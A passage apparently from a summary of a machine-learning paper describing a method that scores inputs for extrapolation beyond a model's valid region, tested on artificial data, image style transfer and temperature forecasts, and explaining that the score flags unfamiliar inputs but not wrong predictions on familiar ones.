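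They tested the method on artificial data, the transfer of visual styles between images, and temperature forecasts, and report that it detects extrapolation effectively without losing accuracy or speed. They judge the score by how well it separates inputs outside the valid region from those inside, regardless of the prediction error. The training also encourages efficient paths for every valid input, however hard its output is to predict. A flag from this model is therefore a warning about the input, and the score isn't designed to catch cases like the sine-wave flows, where the input was familiar but the prediction was wrong.
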